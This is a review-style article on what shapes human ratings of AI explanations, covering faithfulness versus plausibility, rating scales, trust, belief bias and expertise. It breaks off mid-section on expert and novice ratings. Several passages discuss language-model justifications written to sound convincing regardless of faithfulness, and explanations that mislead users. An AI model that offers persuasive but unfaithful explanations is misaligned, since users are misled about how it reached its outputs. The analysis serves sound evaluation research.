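# What biases human ratings of AI explanations: prior knowledge, expectations of accuracy, and trust over time

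## What does a person rate when rating an AI explanation?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a system produced its output. Most current systems are neural networks, and the numbers inside them mean nothing to a reader. Researchers therefore build methods that turn part of the computation, or an account of it, into something a person can look at, such as coloured words, a short written reason or a similar past case. To evaluate a method, they often show participants an output with its explanation and ask them to score the explanation for clarity, quality, helpfulness or satisfaction. This score, called an explanation rating, is usually given on a 5- or 7-point scale.

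A person's rating of an AI explanation reflects how well they could follow it, what they already believed about the subject, how accurate the system seemed, and how much they had come to trust it. Ratings are easy to collect, and an explanation is of little use if nobody can follow it. Whether the other influences matter depends on what the researchers wanted the rating to measure, and many never say.

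### One output, three explanations

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) studied ways to explain a system that classifies online product reviews as genuine or fake. The system marked one gushing review of a Tootlemania children's product as fake.

The first explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the words that mattered most to the output. Here, it shows the review with individual words tinted red or green, more strongly for words that mattered more. A technique sets the tints by working backwards through the network from the output and dividing credit for it among the input words. The map shows which words mattered but not why, so the reader has to guess.

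The second is a written justification, shown in a box with four bullet points: the reviewer bought the product both for a daughter's Christmas and for a son's birthday, which looks contradictory; the praise is generic; the grammar and punctuation are clumsy; and the reviewer gives no reasons for loving the brand. A large language model wrote this text, following instructions that the researchers based on interviews with ten people about how they spot fake reviews. The final instruction asked for a convincing and trustworthy explanation in simple language.

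The third kind, a reasoning trace, was not part of that study. A reasoning model (a language model that produces intermediate text before its final answer) might mention the two gifts, add that a parent can have two children, go back and forth about the superlatives, and settle on "fake". Raw traces can be long and messy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show users what appears to be a summary.

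Saliency maps are one kind of explanation among several. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies, of which 58 used feature importance, the category that includes saliency maps. Twenty used facts about the underlying data, 14 used example cases, 10 used rules, and 8 used counterfactuals, which show what change to the input would have changed the output. These counts overlap because many studies combined several kinds. Nearly all the studies explained single outputs, and only four relied solely on explanations of the model as a whole.

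Studies may ask people whether the coloured words in an explanation make sense, whether a justification is easy to understand and convincing, or whether a trace helps them see how the AI reached its answer. They may also ask how satisfied people are with the explanation and whether they trust the system. These ratings are not interchangeable, even though they all use the same sort of scale.

### Four things a rating might be meant to measure

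*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes how the model reached its output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized many papers for conflating the two, and most for not stating which one they test. In their example, a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend would be better off with an obviously bad explanation than with a plausible one that doesn't reflect the model's reasoning.

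The Tootlemania justification shows how easily this can happen. One of its four points is about punctuation, but the saliency map displays the same review in lower case without full stops. If the classifier received the review in that form, punctuation cannot have affected its decision, however sensible it sounds as a sign of a fake.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. This seems slightly too strong. A rater who knows a single fact about the model, such as that its input contains no punctuation, can reject some explanations without understanding anything else about it. For ordinary participants, who know nothing about the model, the argument looks right, and their ratings measure plausibility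 even when they are asked about faithfulness. Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself. In an erasure test, for instance, researchers delete the words that a saliency map marks as most important, and if the output does not change, the map was wrong about those words.

Palod and colleagues showed participants a model's answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and asked them to rate, for each problem, whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Among people who saw the model's own reasoning trace, 56.5% of responses were favourable, compared with 83.0% among people who saw a justification that a different model had written afterwards to argue that the answer was correct. There were only 25 people per condition, and researchers dispute how faithful reasoning traces are, so this doesn't prove that the less faithful explanation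 got the higher rating. It does show that people answered the question confidently without the information they needed.

*Satisfaction* is a third target. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Users judge it after use, and it depends on their goals. The paper distinguishes satisfaction from goodness, which independent judges assess by checking the explanation on its own against a checklist. *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (Löfström, Hammar and Johansson, 2022) compares earlier surveys and makes a similar distinction, assigning faithfulness to the explanation and satisfaction to the user.

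The last target is *usefulness*, meaning whether the explanation helps someone do something, such as catch the system's mistakes. People can rate how useful an explanation felt, but their performance shows whether it helped, and the two can differ. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a saliency map that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon find the maps that highlight content words more convincing, accept the outputs that come with them, and do better at their task, even though every map would misrepresent what the model did.

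### The questionnaires

Most ratings come from Likert items, which are statements that participants rate by how much they agree or disagree. Some studies use only one item. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) measured the usability of its explanations with a single 7-point item about whether they had helped the participant choose. A single item is quick, but researchers can't use it to check whether people answer consistently. With several items, they can compute Cronbach's alpha, which normally ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when answers to the items are more strongly correlated.

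The Explanation Satisfaction Scale of Hoffman and colleagues has eight items, each with five answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The participant considers whether the explanation

- makes it possible to understand how the system works,
- is satisfying,
- has sufficient detail,
- seems complete,
- tells the user how to use the system,
- is useful to the user's goals,
- shows how accurate the system is,
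- lets the user judge when to trust the system and when not to.

The seventh and eighth items matter most here because they make accuracy and trust part of the score by design. Taken literally, the seventh is about whether the explanation shows how accurate the system is, so an explanation that reveals an inaccurate system should score well on it. Some participants may instead rate whether the system is accurate.

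Hoffman and colleagues started from nine items and asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers whether each was essential. They dropped one, about irrelevant details, because many respondents found it confusing. It was the only item on which agreement counted against the explanation. Agreement with any of the remaining eight counts in the explanation's favor, so a participant who tends to agree with statements will give a high score to any explanation.

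The scale's alpha was 0.86, which is good, but the evidence that it can distinguish good explanations from bad ones is much weaker. Eight volunteers rated explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. Experts wrote the good versions, and the researchers wrote bad ones with sparse content and some errors. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large gap that fell short of conventional statistical significance. (Eight five-point items add up to at most 40, so the volunteers must have used a different version or scoring method.) No AI system generated any of these explanations.

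Another instrument, the System Causability Scale, has ten five-point items. *APOLLO* (2024) used it to assess explanations that warn people about phishing emails, adding up the answers and dividing by 50. In one item, participants rate whether the data included all the relevant known causal factors. They can judge this only from what they already know about phishing, so their prior knowledge directly affects the score.

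Ratings of several qualities may all reflect one overall impression. In the fake-review study, 166 participants compared saliency maps with written justifications on six qualities. Naveed and colleagues found that answers about satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and those about trust and decision support at about 0.96. Only mental effort was somewhat less closely related to the rest. The researchers attributed this to a halo effect, in which an overall impression colours every answer. The format probably strengthened the effect, since each question asked which of the two explanations was better, and anyone with a clear favourite could answer them all without thinking about each quality. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found a similar pattern without such comparisons. Participants scored explanations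 in 30 scenarios, and most of the qualities, including trust and completeness, rose and fell together.

### Trust in the model and trust in the explanation

Studies often include both a trust questionnaire and a satisfaction scale, and the two usually measure different things. On the trust scale that Hoffman and colleagues recommend, users rate whether the tool works well, whether its outputs are predictable, and whether they can count on it to be correct. These items measure trust in the model, which is different from trust in the explanation, the belief that the explanation describes the model accurately.

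Trust in the model and trust in the explanation can move in opposite directions. Suppose the saliency map shows that the fake-review detector relied heavily on the word "daughter". A user who believes the map should trust the detector less. Another user may trust the detector after seeing it get hundreds of reviews right, but think its coloured words are nonsense. A study that measures only trust in the model would score the first explanation as a failure, even though an explanation of a bad model should lower trust in it.

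Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020), in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, reviewed 21 comparative user studies from 19 publications, mostly from conferences on human-computer interaction and recommender systems. Fifteen of the studies measured trust in the model. Seventeen included explanations, and only three of those measured trust in the explanation. At least eleven of the same seventeen measured trust in the model, since only four of the 21 studies had no explanations.

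The review covers 2015 to 2019 and excluded papers that looked at few aspects of evaluation, so its exact proportions should not be applied to current work. The newer healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found a similar pattern. It lists 29 of its 82 studies as measuring trust, which it defines as confidence in the system's competence. It lists 27 as measuring usefulness, 11 as measuring satisfaction, and one as measuring whether the explanation was correct about the model's reasoning. This review included only studies with human participants, so it would not cover tests of faithfulness that need no participants.

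Researchers have also questioned the trust questionnaires themselves. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most commonly used one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers fitted two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than the single scale the questionnaire assumes. Some researchers avoid self-reports altogether. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) lists unreliability and misread items among the complaints about self-reports, and instead measures reliance, meaning whether people follow the system's output. Reliance is a different outcome again, because a person can follow advice without thinking highly of the explanation that came with it.

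### A simple measurement model

It helps to write down what goes into a rating. As a first approximation:

*R* = *Q* + *B* + *A* + *T* + *H* + *ε*

| Term | Meaning | In the fake-review example, it raises the rating when |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | the explanation rating | (this is the score itself) |
| *Q* | quality of the explanation, in the sense the study cares about | the reasons are clear, if clarity is the target |
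| *B* | agreement with prior belief | the rater already thought that fake reviews gush |
| *A* | perceived accuracy of the model | the last few verdicts looked right |
| *T* | current trust in the model | the rater has come to feel safe relying on the detector |
| *H* | the rater's habits | the rater gives nearly everything a 4 or 5 |
| *ε* | noise | the rater misreads a question in a lucky direction |

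Researchers mostly want to compare two explanation methods, so what matters is the difference between average ratings. Writing Δ for "the average for one method minus the average for the other":

Δ*R* = Δ*Q* + Δ*B* + Δ*A* + Δ*T* + Δ*H* + Δ*ε*

Researchers want to measure Δ*Q* but observe Δ*R*. Adding participants shrinks Δ*ε* towards zero, and having the same people rate both methods removes Δ*H*, as long as their habits stay the same. Neither step affects the other terms. In a hypothetical study with a 7-point scale, written justifications are truly better than saliency maps by 0.5 points, but the researchers show the maps with a more accurate classifier, and its accuracy adds 0.8 points to the maps' ratings. The maps would then score 0.3 points higher with either fifty or five thousand participants, and the larger sample would make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

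Agreement with prior belief is hard to control for because it depends on both the rater and the explanation. Randomly assigning people to the two methods makes their beliefs similar on average in both groups, but Δ*B* remains if one method produces reasons that most people already believe.

The equation is too simple because a 7-point scale has a ceiling and the terms affect one another. People trust a model more when it looks accurate, and a good explanation may also increase their trust. Statistics has three words for the main ways an outside factor can affect a comparison.

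A **confounder** influences both what the study compares and the outcome. Suppose participants choose which explanation to see, and experts, who rate more harshly, mostly choose saliency maps. The maps will get lower scores even if they are just as good as the other explanations, because expertise affected both the choice and the score.

A **mediator** is a variable through which one thing affects another. Trust is a mediator when a fluent written justification raises a participant's trust in the detector and the higher trust then raises the rating. The explanation caused this part of the rating, so it is not obvious that a researcher should subtract it. The explanation did not cause the trust participants had before they read it, so it matters whether the study measures trust before or after they read it.

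A **moderator** is a variable that changes the size of an effect. For example, adding a written justification to a saliency map may not help at all when a review is plainly fake, but help a great deal when the case is hard. Case difficulty then moderates the advantage of the written format, and an average across all cases would overstate that advantage for easy cases and understate it for hard ones.

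### When an influence counts as a bias

What *Q* includes depends on what the rating is for, so part of another term in the equation can count as bias for one purpose but belong in *Q* for another.

In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), ten novices and ten experts in machine learning used three kinds of explanation in a no-code program for building models, then completed the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. Novices rated the explanations more favourably overall, though with only twenty people the evidence is weak (*p* = 0.082), and experts were more critical of the detail and completeness. Developers can use the novices' scores to learn whether novices feel well served, but correcting those scores for lack of expertise would remove that information. Neither group's scores measure whether the explanations are faithful to the models, and the experts' lower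 scores are not necessarily closer to the truth.

The same goes for a low score. Say a novice gives a saliency map two points out of seven because the coloured words mean nothing to him. As a measure of faithfulness that score is an error, since the map may be a perfectly accurate record of what the classifier used. As a measure of clarity to novices it is a finding, and probably the one the designers most need. (Comparing his score with an expert's also assumes that the questions mean the same thing to both, which researchers can test.)

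Perceived accuracy works this way too. A company that wants to know whether customers like its fake-review detector as a whole can leave *A* in the rating, because customers will experience the explanation and the accuracy together. A researcher choosing an explanation method for next year's model has to remove *A* from the rating, because that model will make different mistakes.

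## Do people prefer explanations that match what they already believe?

They often do, but the direct evidence is thin. Psychologists have shown for decades that people judge arguments partly by whether they already agree with the conclusion. AI researchers have found a similar effect when people predict a model's output or choose between two models. Few studies have tested the effect on ratings of explanations, and the closest ones found weaker and more mixed results.

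### Belief bias in logic puzzles

Psychologists use the term *belief bias* for the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable and not by its logic. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, set the pattern for most later experiments. They gave 24 students short passages on current affairs and asked whether a certain conclusion had to follow if everything in the passage was true. One problem rested on two premises:

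- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.

If nothing addictive is inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, then some cigarettes are not addictive. This argument is valid, though hardly anyone believes its conclusion. The same premises don't prove that some addictive things are not cigarettes. That conclusion is true, but the premises would also hold if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

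Each student judged one argument of each type, on four different topics. The table shows how many accepted the conclusion.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

When students agreed with a conclusion, whether the argument was valid made no difference to whether they accepted it. Two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, found a similar pattern, although validity now made some difference for believable conclusions too. In the last experiment, the instructions stressed twice that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed logically, but they still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 6% of those with unbelievable ones.

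Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept a conclusion they agree with uncritically, and check the logic mainly when they disagree. Later work counts against this as a general rule. In *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) reanalysed 22 studies in which 993 participants had rated how sure they were that arguments were valid or invalid. People were more willing to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable, whether or not the argument was valid. Overall, believability did not change how well they could tell valid arguments from invalid ones, though this varied with reasoning ability. The average may also combine different kinds of answers, as *When fast logic meets slow belief* raises the possibility that some come purely from logic and others purely from belief.

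These accounts have different consequences for explanation ratings. If agreeing with an explanation raises its rating by a fixed amount, ratings can still distinguish good explanations from bad ones that people agree with equally. But if people stop checking an explanation whenever they agree with it, their ratings of those explanations contain almost no information about quality.

*Confirmation bias* is a broader tendency to seek, favour and remember information that agrees with what one already thinks. Belief bias can occur even when people have no personal stake in the answer, such as whether all addictive things are cigarettes.

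### How belief gets into a rating

Take the fake-review detector and its saliency map again. A rater who knows nothing about the detector can still score the map, probably like this:

1. The rater reads the review and decides whether it is fake.
2. That decision rests on some evidence, such as the superlatives.
3. The rater compares the highlighted words with that evidence.
4. The rater gives a high score if they match and a low score if they don't.

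None of these steps requires any information about what the detector did. The students in 1983 had the premises in front of them and could have checked the logic. A rater usually has nothing comparable to check, so belief may well have more influence on ratings than on answers to a logic puzzle.

The order in which people read the parts of an argument may also matter. *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* reports that the influence of belief in the 1983 experiments was mainly associated with participants who referred to the conclusion first, while those who started from the premises reasoned better. An interface that shows the AI's verdict above its reasons encourages people to start from the conclusion.

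In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Many paid little attention to the explanations, particularly if the AI's answer matched their own. Some raters may do the same, and their high scores would mostly reflect agreement with the AI's answer.

### A mathematical model of the comparison

In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) expressed the comparison as a formula and tested it. In their theory, people who see no explanation expect an AI to answer as they would themselves, which the researchers call belief projection. When people see an explanation, they compare it with the one they would have given for each possible answer, and shift their expectation towards the answer whose explanation matches best.

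The test used 89 photographs, of which an image classifier had labelled 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Participants saw two possible labels for each photograph, one of them correct, and guessed which one the classifier had chosen. The 41 people who saw no explanations picked the correct label in 73% of trials, more than double the classifier's success rate on these photographs. This result is equally consistent with belief projection, because people find such photographs easy to label, and with a general expectation that AI is good at recognising objects. To tell the two apart, researchers would need photographs that most people label incorrectly.

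Another 46 people made the same guesses with the help of saliency maps. To find out what these people would compare the maps with, the researchers asked separate groups to draw around the parts of each photograph that mattered for each label. The model then combines the two ingredients using Bayes' rule:

*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) = *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) *P*(*c* | *x*) / Σ *p*(*e* | *c*′, *x*) *P*(*c*′ | *x*)

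Here *x* is the photograph, *c* is one of the labels and *e* is the saliency map. *P*(*c* | *x*) is the share of people who chose the label without an explanation, and the sum in the denominator runs over both labels. The remaining term measures how well the map fits the label:

*p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) = *λ* exp[−*λ*(1 − *s*)]

The similarity *s* between the map and the average drawing runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same pattern). *λ* sets how sharply the fit falls as similarity drops, and it is the only number the researchers had to estimate from people's answers.

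Suppose 73% of people expect the classifier to choose "toaster" and 27% expect "quill". The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the toaster drawing and 0.8 to the quill drawing, and *λ* is 3. The map then multiplies the odds of "quill" over "toaster" by exp(3 × 0.5), or about 4.5, and the predicted share of people choosing "quill" rises from 27% to 62%.

In the experiment, the maps raised the share of correct guesses by 14 percentage points on photographs that the classifier had got wrong, and slightly lowered it on the rest. Across photographs, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with people's success at guessing. Part of this correlation arises because the model starts from the answers that people gave without explanations. But the full model predicted people's answers better than that starting point alone (*p* = .006), so the comparison with the drawings improved its predictions.

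This study measured prediction and did not ask participants to score the maps. If people rate explanations by how well they match their own reasons, their ratings should roughly reflect *s*, but that would need to be tested.

### How belief can change which method wins

Belief projection is a problem when researchers evaluate explanations by asking people to predict a model's output. If the model is usually right, participants can do well by ignoring the explanation and answering the question themselves. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, tested whether this affects which explanation method performs best.

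The researchers used language models that answer a question by picking words from a Wikipedia passage. The good model was right on about 75% of the questions. They trained the poor model to take the last word of the question and return the first place where it appears in the passage. For example, one question was when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded. The correct answer is the 9th century, but the rule gives "recorded".

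Participants saw the passage either without highlights or with the most important words highlighted. One highlighting method, plain gradients, measures how much the output would change if each input word changed slightly. The other, integrated gradients, adds up these measurements along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one, which fixes some theoretical flaws of plain gradients. For each of 35 questions, the 123 participants marked the words they expected the model to return and then saw its real answer. The researchers discarded each participant's first 15 answers as practice.

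| Model | Highlighting | Matched the model's answer | Matched the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | None | 16% | 48% |
| Poor | Integrated gradients | 58% | 22% |
| Poor | Plain gradients | 69% | 6% |
| Good | None | 45% | 46% |
| Good | Integrated gradients | 84% | 88% |
| Good | Plain gradients | 79% | 81% |

Without highlighting, people gave the true answer three times as often as the poor model's answer, even though they saw what the model had really done after every question. They never worked out its rule. (At least a third of their answers matched neither, so some people were probably guessing.)

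Both kinds of highlighting helped a great deal. Integrated gradients did better than plain gradients with the good model (84% to 79%) but worse with the poor model (58% to 69%), where people's own answers were no longer a useful guide. Earlier studies had mostly used good models, so a researcher relying on them alone would have recommended integrated gradients.

The researchers also ran a version with distractor sentences, which fool reading models but not people. Plain gradients still led with the poor model, 72% to 63%. With the good model, people who saw plain gradients matched the true answer 60% of the time and the model's answer only 49% of the time, which suggests they had partly gone back to answering the questions themselves.

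Belief bias is a plausible reason for the reversal, but the experiment can't establish it because the two models differ in more than how humanlike their answers look. The poor model follows a one-line rule, and plain gradients may show that rule more clearly.

In a second experiment, 48 people saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the model they thought would perform better in the real world. When choosing between a good model and a poor one, they were right 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers then replaced the poor model with a middling one that was still clearly worse than the good model but gave answers that roughly matched what people expected. Participants still chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients, but only 52% of the time with integrated gradients,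 which is about chance.

Participants also described how they thought the worse model would fail. In the harder comparison, they complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant in half of their comments about integrated gradients, compared with about 15% of those about plain gradients. These comments are the closest either experiment came to collecting ratings, and they suggest that participants would have rated integrated gradients poorly. The main results are predictions and choices, which are only indirect evidence about ratings.

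The complaints don't show that integrated gradients were wrong, either. González and colleagues leave open the possibility that this method was the more faithful of the two. Its highlights may have looked irrelevant because the model really did rely on odd words. If so, ranking the methods by human ratings would favor the less faithful one because it looked more sensible.

### What people say they like

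In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) had 698 people rank six written explanations of an AI decision, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and give their reasons. In 135 responses (19.3%), people said they preferred an explanation because of the features it named. They cited employment and income in the loan scenario ("income matters", wrote one) and browsing history in the film scenarios. Such reasons were least common in the medical scenarios, probably because fewer people have firm views about which measurements predict heart trouble.

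The 19.3% is the share of people who mentioned features, and it doesn't measure the size of the effect because people are often poor judges of what swayed them. In the 1983 experiments, students who rejected a valid argument because of its unbelievable conclusion tended to justify themselves with irrelevant information. Three-quarters of the responses that Ahn and colleagues collected praised qualities such as ease or clarity, and an explanation may well seem clearer when it names the cause the reader already had in mind.

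Overall, people preferred the explanation that listed every factor. Ahn and colleagues had expected satisfaction with short explanations to depend more on whether they named the feature the reader expected. A complete list rarely leaves that feature out, which may be part of its appeal, although people also said they liked the detail.

Some participants objected to any mention of gender, marriage or age, because they thought these were irrelevant to the decision or because they disliked profiling. That is a reasonable view of how a bank should decide. But if a bank's model did use age, these participants would mark down the explanation that included it, even though it would be the one most worth reading.

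Other recent studies found smaller effects or none. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people used an AI fact-checker and rated how useful its explanations were. Whether they already knew something about a claim mostly made no difference, except that people with no such knowledge rated explanations of the verdict as more useful than no explanation. But knowing about a claim is different from agreeing with the verdict, so the comparison could easily miss belief bias.

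Political leaning is a better proxy for belief. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants labelled news articles with help from a language model, and their political leaning had little effect on their decisions. Explanations made every group more confident, even when the AI's labels differed from the reference labels. The study measured decisions and confidence, and the results might have been different for ratings of the explanations.

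If people score explanations against their own beliefs, different people should give the same explanation different scores. In *UNIREX* (2021), five people rated how plausible the highlighted words were as explanations of 50 sentiment predictions. Their agreement was 0.16 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Belief bias could explain this low agreement, but so could carelessness, and the measure counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement.

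### Explanations that strengthen misconceptions

Explanations also change the beliefs that raters judge them against, and they do so unevenly. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, measured how people's beliefs and decisions changed after they saw explanations.

In one of their two studies, 153 property experts estimated how much location, a balcony and the local share of Green voters added to or took off the price of a flat. Some of them then saw an AI's price predictions with an explanation that gave each feature's contribution in euros. Afterwards all the experts estimated the contributions again. Bauer and colleagues treated each new belief as a weighted average:

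new belief = *a* × old belief + (1 − *a*) × explanation

An explanation counted as confirming if it pointed in the same direction as the expert's earlier belief, for example if the expert believed that a balcony raises the price and the explanation showed the same. The estimated weight on the explanation was about 0.47 when it confirmed the earlier belief and 0.30 when it conflicted with it. At these weights, an expert whose belief differed from the explanation by €400 would move about €190 towards a confirming explanation and €120 towards a conflicting one. For beliefs that experts held confidently, the weights were 0.45 for confirming explanations and 0.15 for conflicting ones. For less confident beliefs, the difference was not statistically significant.

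The explanations covered flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The experts who had seen them also applied what they had learned about Green voters when they then priced a flat in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market.

The other study shows the harm this can do. 607 lay people decided whether to invest money with borrowers based on ten of the borrowers' personal traits. Participants already suspected that very competitive people would not repay, and the AI's explanations showed competitiveness counting against repayment. After the AI was removed, people who had seen explanations gave this trait about two and a half times as much weight as before. They had also relied heavily on agreeableness, which the explanations showed to be almost irrelevant. They relied on it less while the explanations were on the screen, but went back to it once the explanations were gone.

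The investors relied too heavily on the belief that the explanations had confirmed. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, investors who saw explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction. Overall, investors with explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those with predictions alone, and a similar gap remained after the AI was removed.

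A persuasive explanation can also change what a rater believes, so the rater may then judge it against a view that came from the explanation itself. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people rated how plausible an answer to a question was, from impossible to very likely. Reading a language model's arguments for or against the answer shifted their ratings.

People can also change their minds when an AI contradicts them. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people diagnose patients from short descriptions, listen to scripted AI advice with a brief reason, and then decide again. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Their confidence rose after agreement and barely moved after contradiction. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but even an unbiased person would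 change their answer more often after disagreement than after agreement. Participants also gave up their own view nearly half the time when contradicted, which suggests they weren't strongly attached to it.

The same paper describes an earlier experiment that measured something closer to a rating. Mental-health professionals and students found an AI recommendation more trustworthy when it matched their own preliminary diagnosis. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed participants pairs of explanations that contradicted each other. Some participants fell back on what they already believed, while others examined the explanations more critically.

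### Isn't prior belief legitimate evidence?

Much of this behaviour may be sensible. Someone who knows that fake reviews tend to gush can reasonably expect a competent detector to pick up on gushing, so an explanation that highlights the superlatives is more likely to be faithful than one that highlights "daughter". Trippas and colleagues note that relying on prior belief is often thought to be useful, even though it causes errors when people have to judge the form of an argument.

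The reply is correct under certain conditions. By Bayes' rule, looking sensible is evidence that an explanation is faithful only if faithful explanations look sensible more often than unfaithful ones do. Suppose a rater initially gives an explanation a 50% chance of being faithful, then sees that it looks sensible. The table gives the new probability for four hypothetical cases.

| | Unfaithful explanations look sensible 30% of the time | Unfaithful explanations look sensible 95% of the time |
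|---|---|---|
| Faithful explanations look sensible 90% of the time | 75% | 49% |
| Faithful explanations look sensible 20% of the time | 40% | 17% |

The reply applies to the 75% case, where the model relies on sensible features and the explanation method highlights more or less random words when it fails. The right-hand column is closer to a justification that a language model has written to sound convincing. Such a justification will look sensible whether or not it is faithful, so looking sensible is not evidence that it is faithful. The bottom row resembles the poor model that González and colleagues built. Faithful explanations of that model look absurd, so a sensible one is probably wrong.

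Raters seldom know which of these cases they are in. Explanations are also most needed in the bottom row, because one of the main reasons for wanting them is to catch models that rely on the wrong things. Researchers can remove the influence of prior belief by using fictitious subjects, or they can deliberately include poor models, but a rater looking at a single explanation can't do either.

The reply is stronger against Bauer and colleagues, who argue that a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with what they already thought. This is true if the person knows how reliable the explanation is. Someone who doesn't know could reasonably take a strange explanation as a sign that the system is faulty and give it less weight, especially when they are confident in their own view. The property experts did this, so they may have been less biased than they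 appear. The lay investors are harder to defend, because they made worse decisions than people who had seen no explanations.

Prior belief is most useful for judging the model, such as when a faithful map shows that the detector relied on "daughter". But if the questionnaire covers only the explanation, raters who object to the detector can only record this by giving the map a lower rating, even though the fault is the detector's.

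## Do experts and novices rate the same explanation differently?

Experts and novices often rate the same explanation differently, but experts are not always harsher. In the best-controlled experiments, people rated explanations higher in a subject they knew than in an unfamiliar one when the AI was right, and lower when it was wrong. Knowledge of AI seems to matter more for which kind of explanation people prefer. Few studies have compared experts' and novices' ratings directly, and most of those are too small to show how large the gap is.

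### Three kinds of background

"Expert" can mean someone who knows the subject, someone who knows AI, or someone who is familiar with the particular item being judged. In the fake-review detector example, an employee who has moderated product reviews for years knows the subject, and a programmer who has trained text classifiers knows AI. A parent who owns the Tootlemania product may know neither, but can tell whether the review describes it correctly.

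Knowing the subject mainly helps people notice mistakes. The moderator may see that a verdict is wrong, or that a highlighted word is irrelevant, and mark the explanation down for a fault a novice would miss. Subject knowledge can also raise a rating, because an expert can fill in what a short explanation leaves out. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) suggest that this is why an earlier study by Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf found that explanations increased trust among subject experts but not among other people.

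Knowing about AI helps people interpret the format of an explanation. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) describes fieldwork in which business analysts took an AI's accuracy score as a sign that it was good or bad overall, while data scientists saw information about the types of error it made. People who know AI may also want more detail. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises a study by Zöller and colleagues in which 36 people used a system that builds models automatically. Machine-learning experts concentrated on the individual processing steps and their intermediate outputs, while other users prioritised a simpler model that imitates the whole. Experts may therefore find an explanation incomplete even when it satisfies other users.

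Technical-looking output can also impress people who don't understand it, including AI students as well as novices.

Raters who are familiar with an item can check the explanation against what they already know, but they also need it less, so familiarity could raise or lower their ratings. There is little evidence on this. In the fact-checking study described earlier, knowing something about a claim mostly made no difference to how useful people found the explanation. A person's familiarity also varies from item to item, so a single question about expertise at the end of a study can't measure it.

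### Knowing the subject

It is hard to find two groups of people who differ only in expertise, so Ford and Keane had the same people act as both experts and novices. They used a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. Any English speaker is an expert in the ordinary digits 0 to 9, but very few can read the digits of Kannada, an Indian language.

The 96 participants saw 21 items of each kind. Each item showed a handwritten digit, the network's answer, and three similar digits from the training data that had influenced it. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the answer was correct and how helpful the explanation was. The researchers chose the items so that the network was wrong on nine of the 21 items of each kind.

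| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness when the network was right | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness when the network was wrong | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Perceived correctness when the network was right | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Perceived correctness when the network was wrong | 2.15 | 3.15 |

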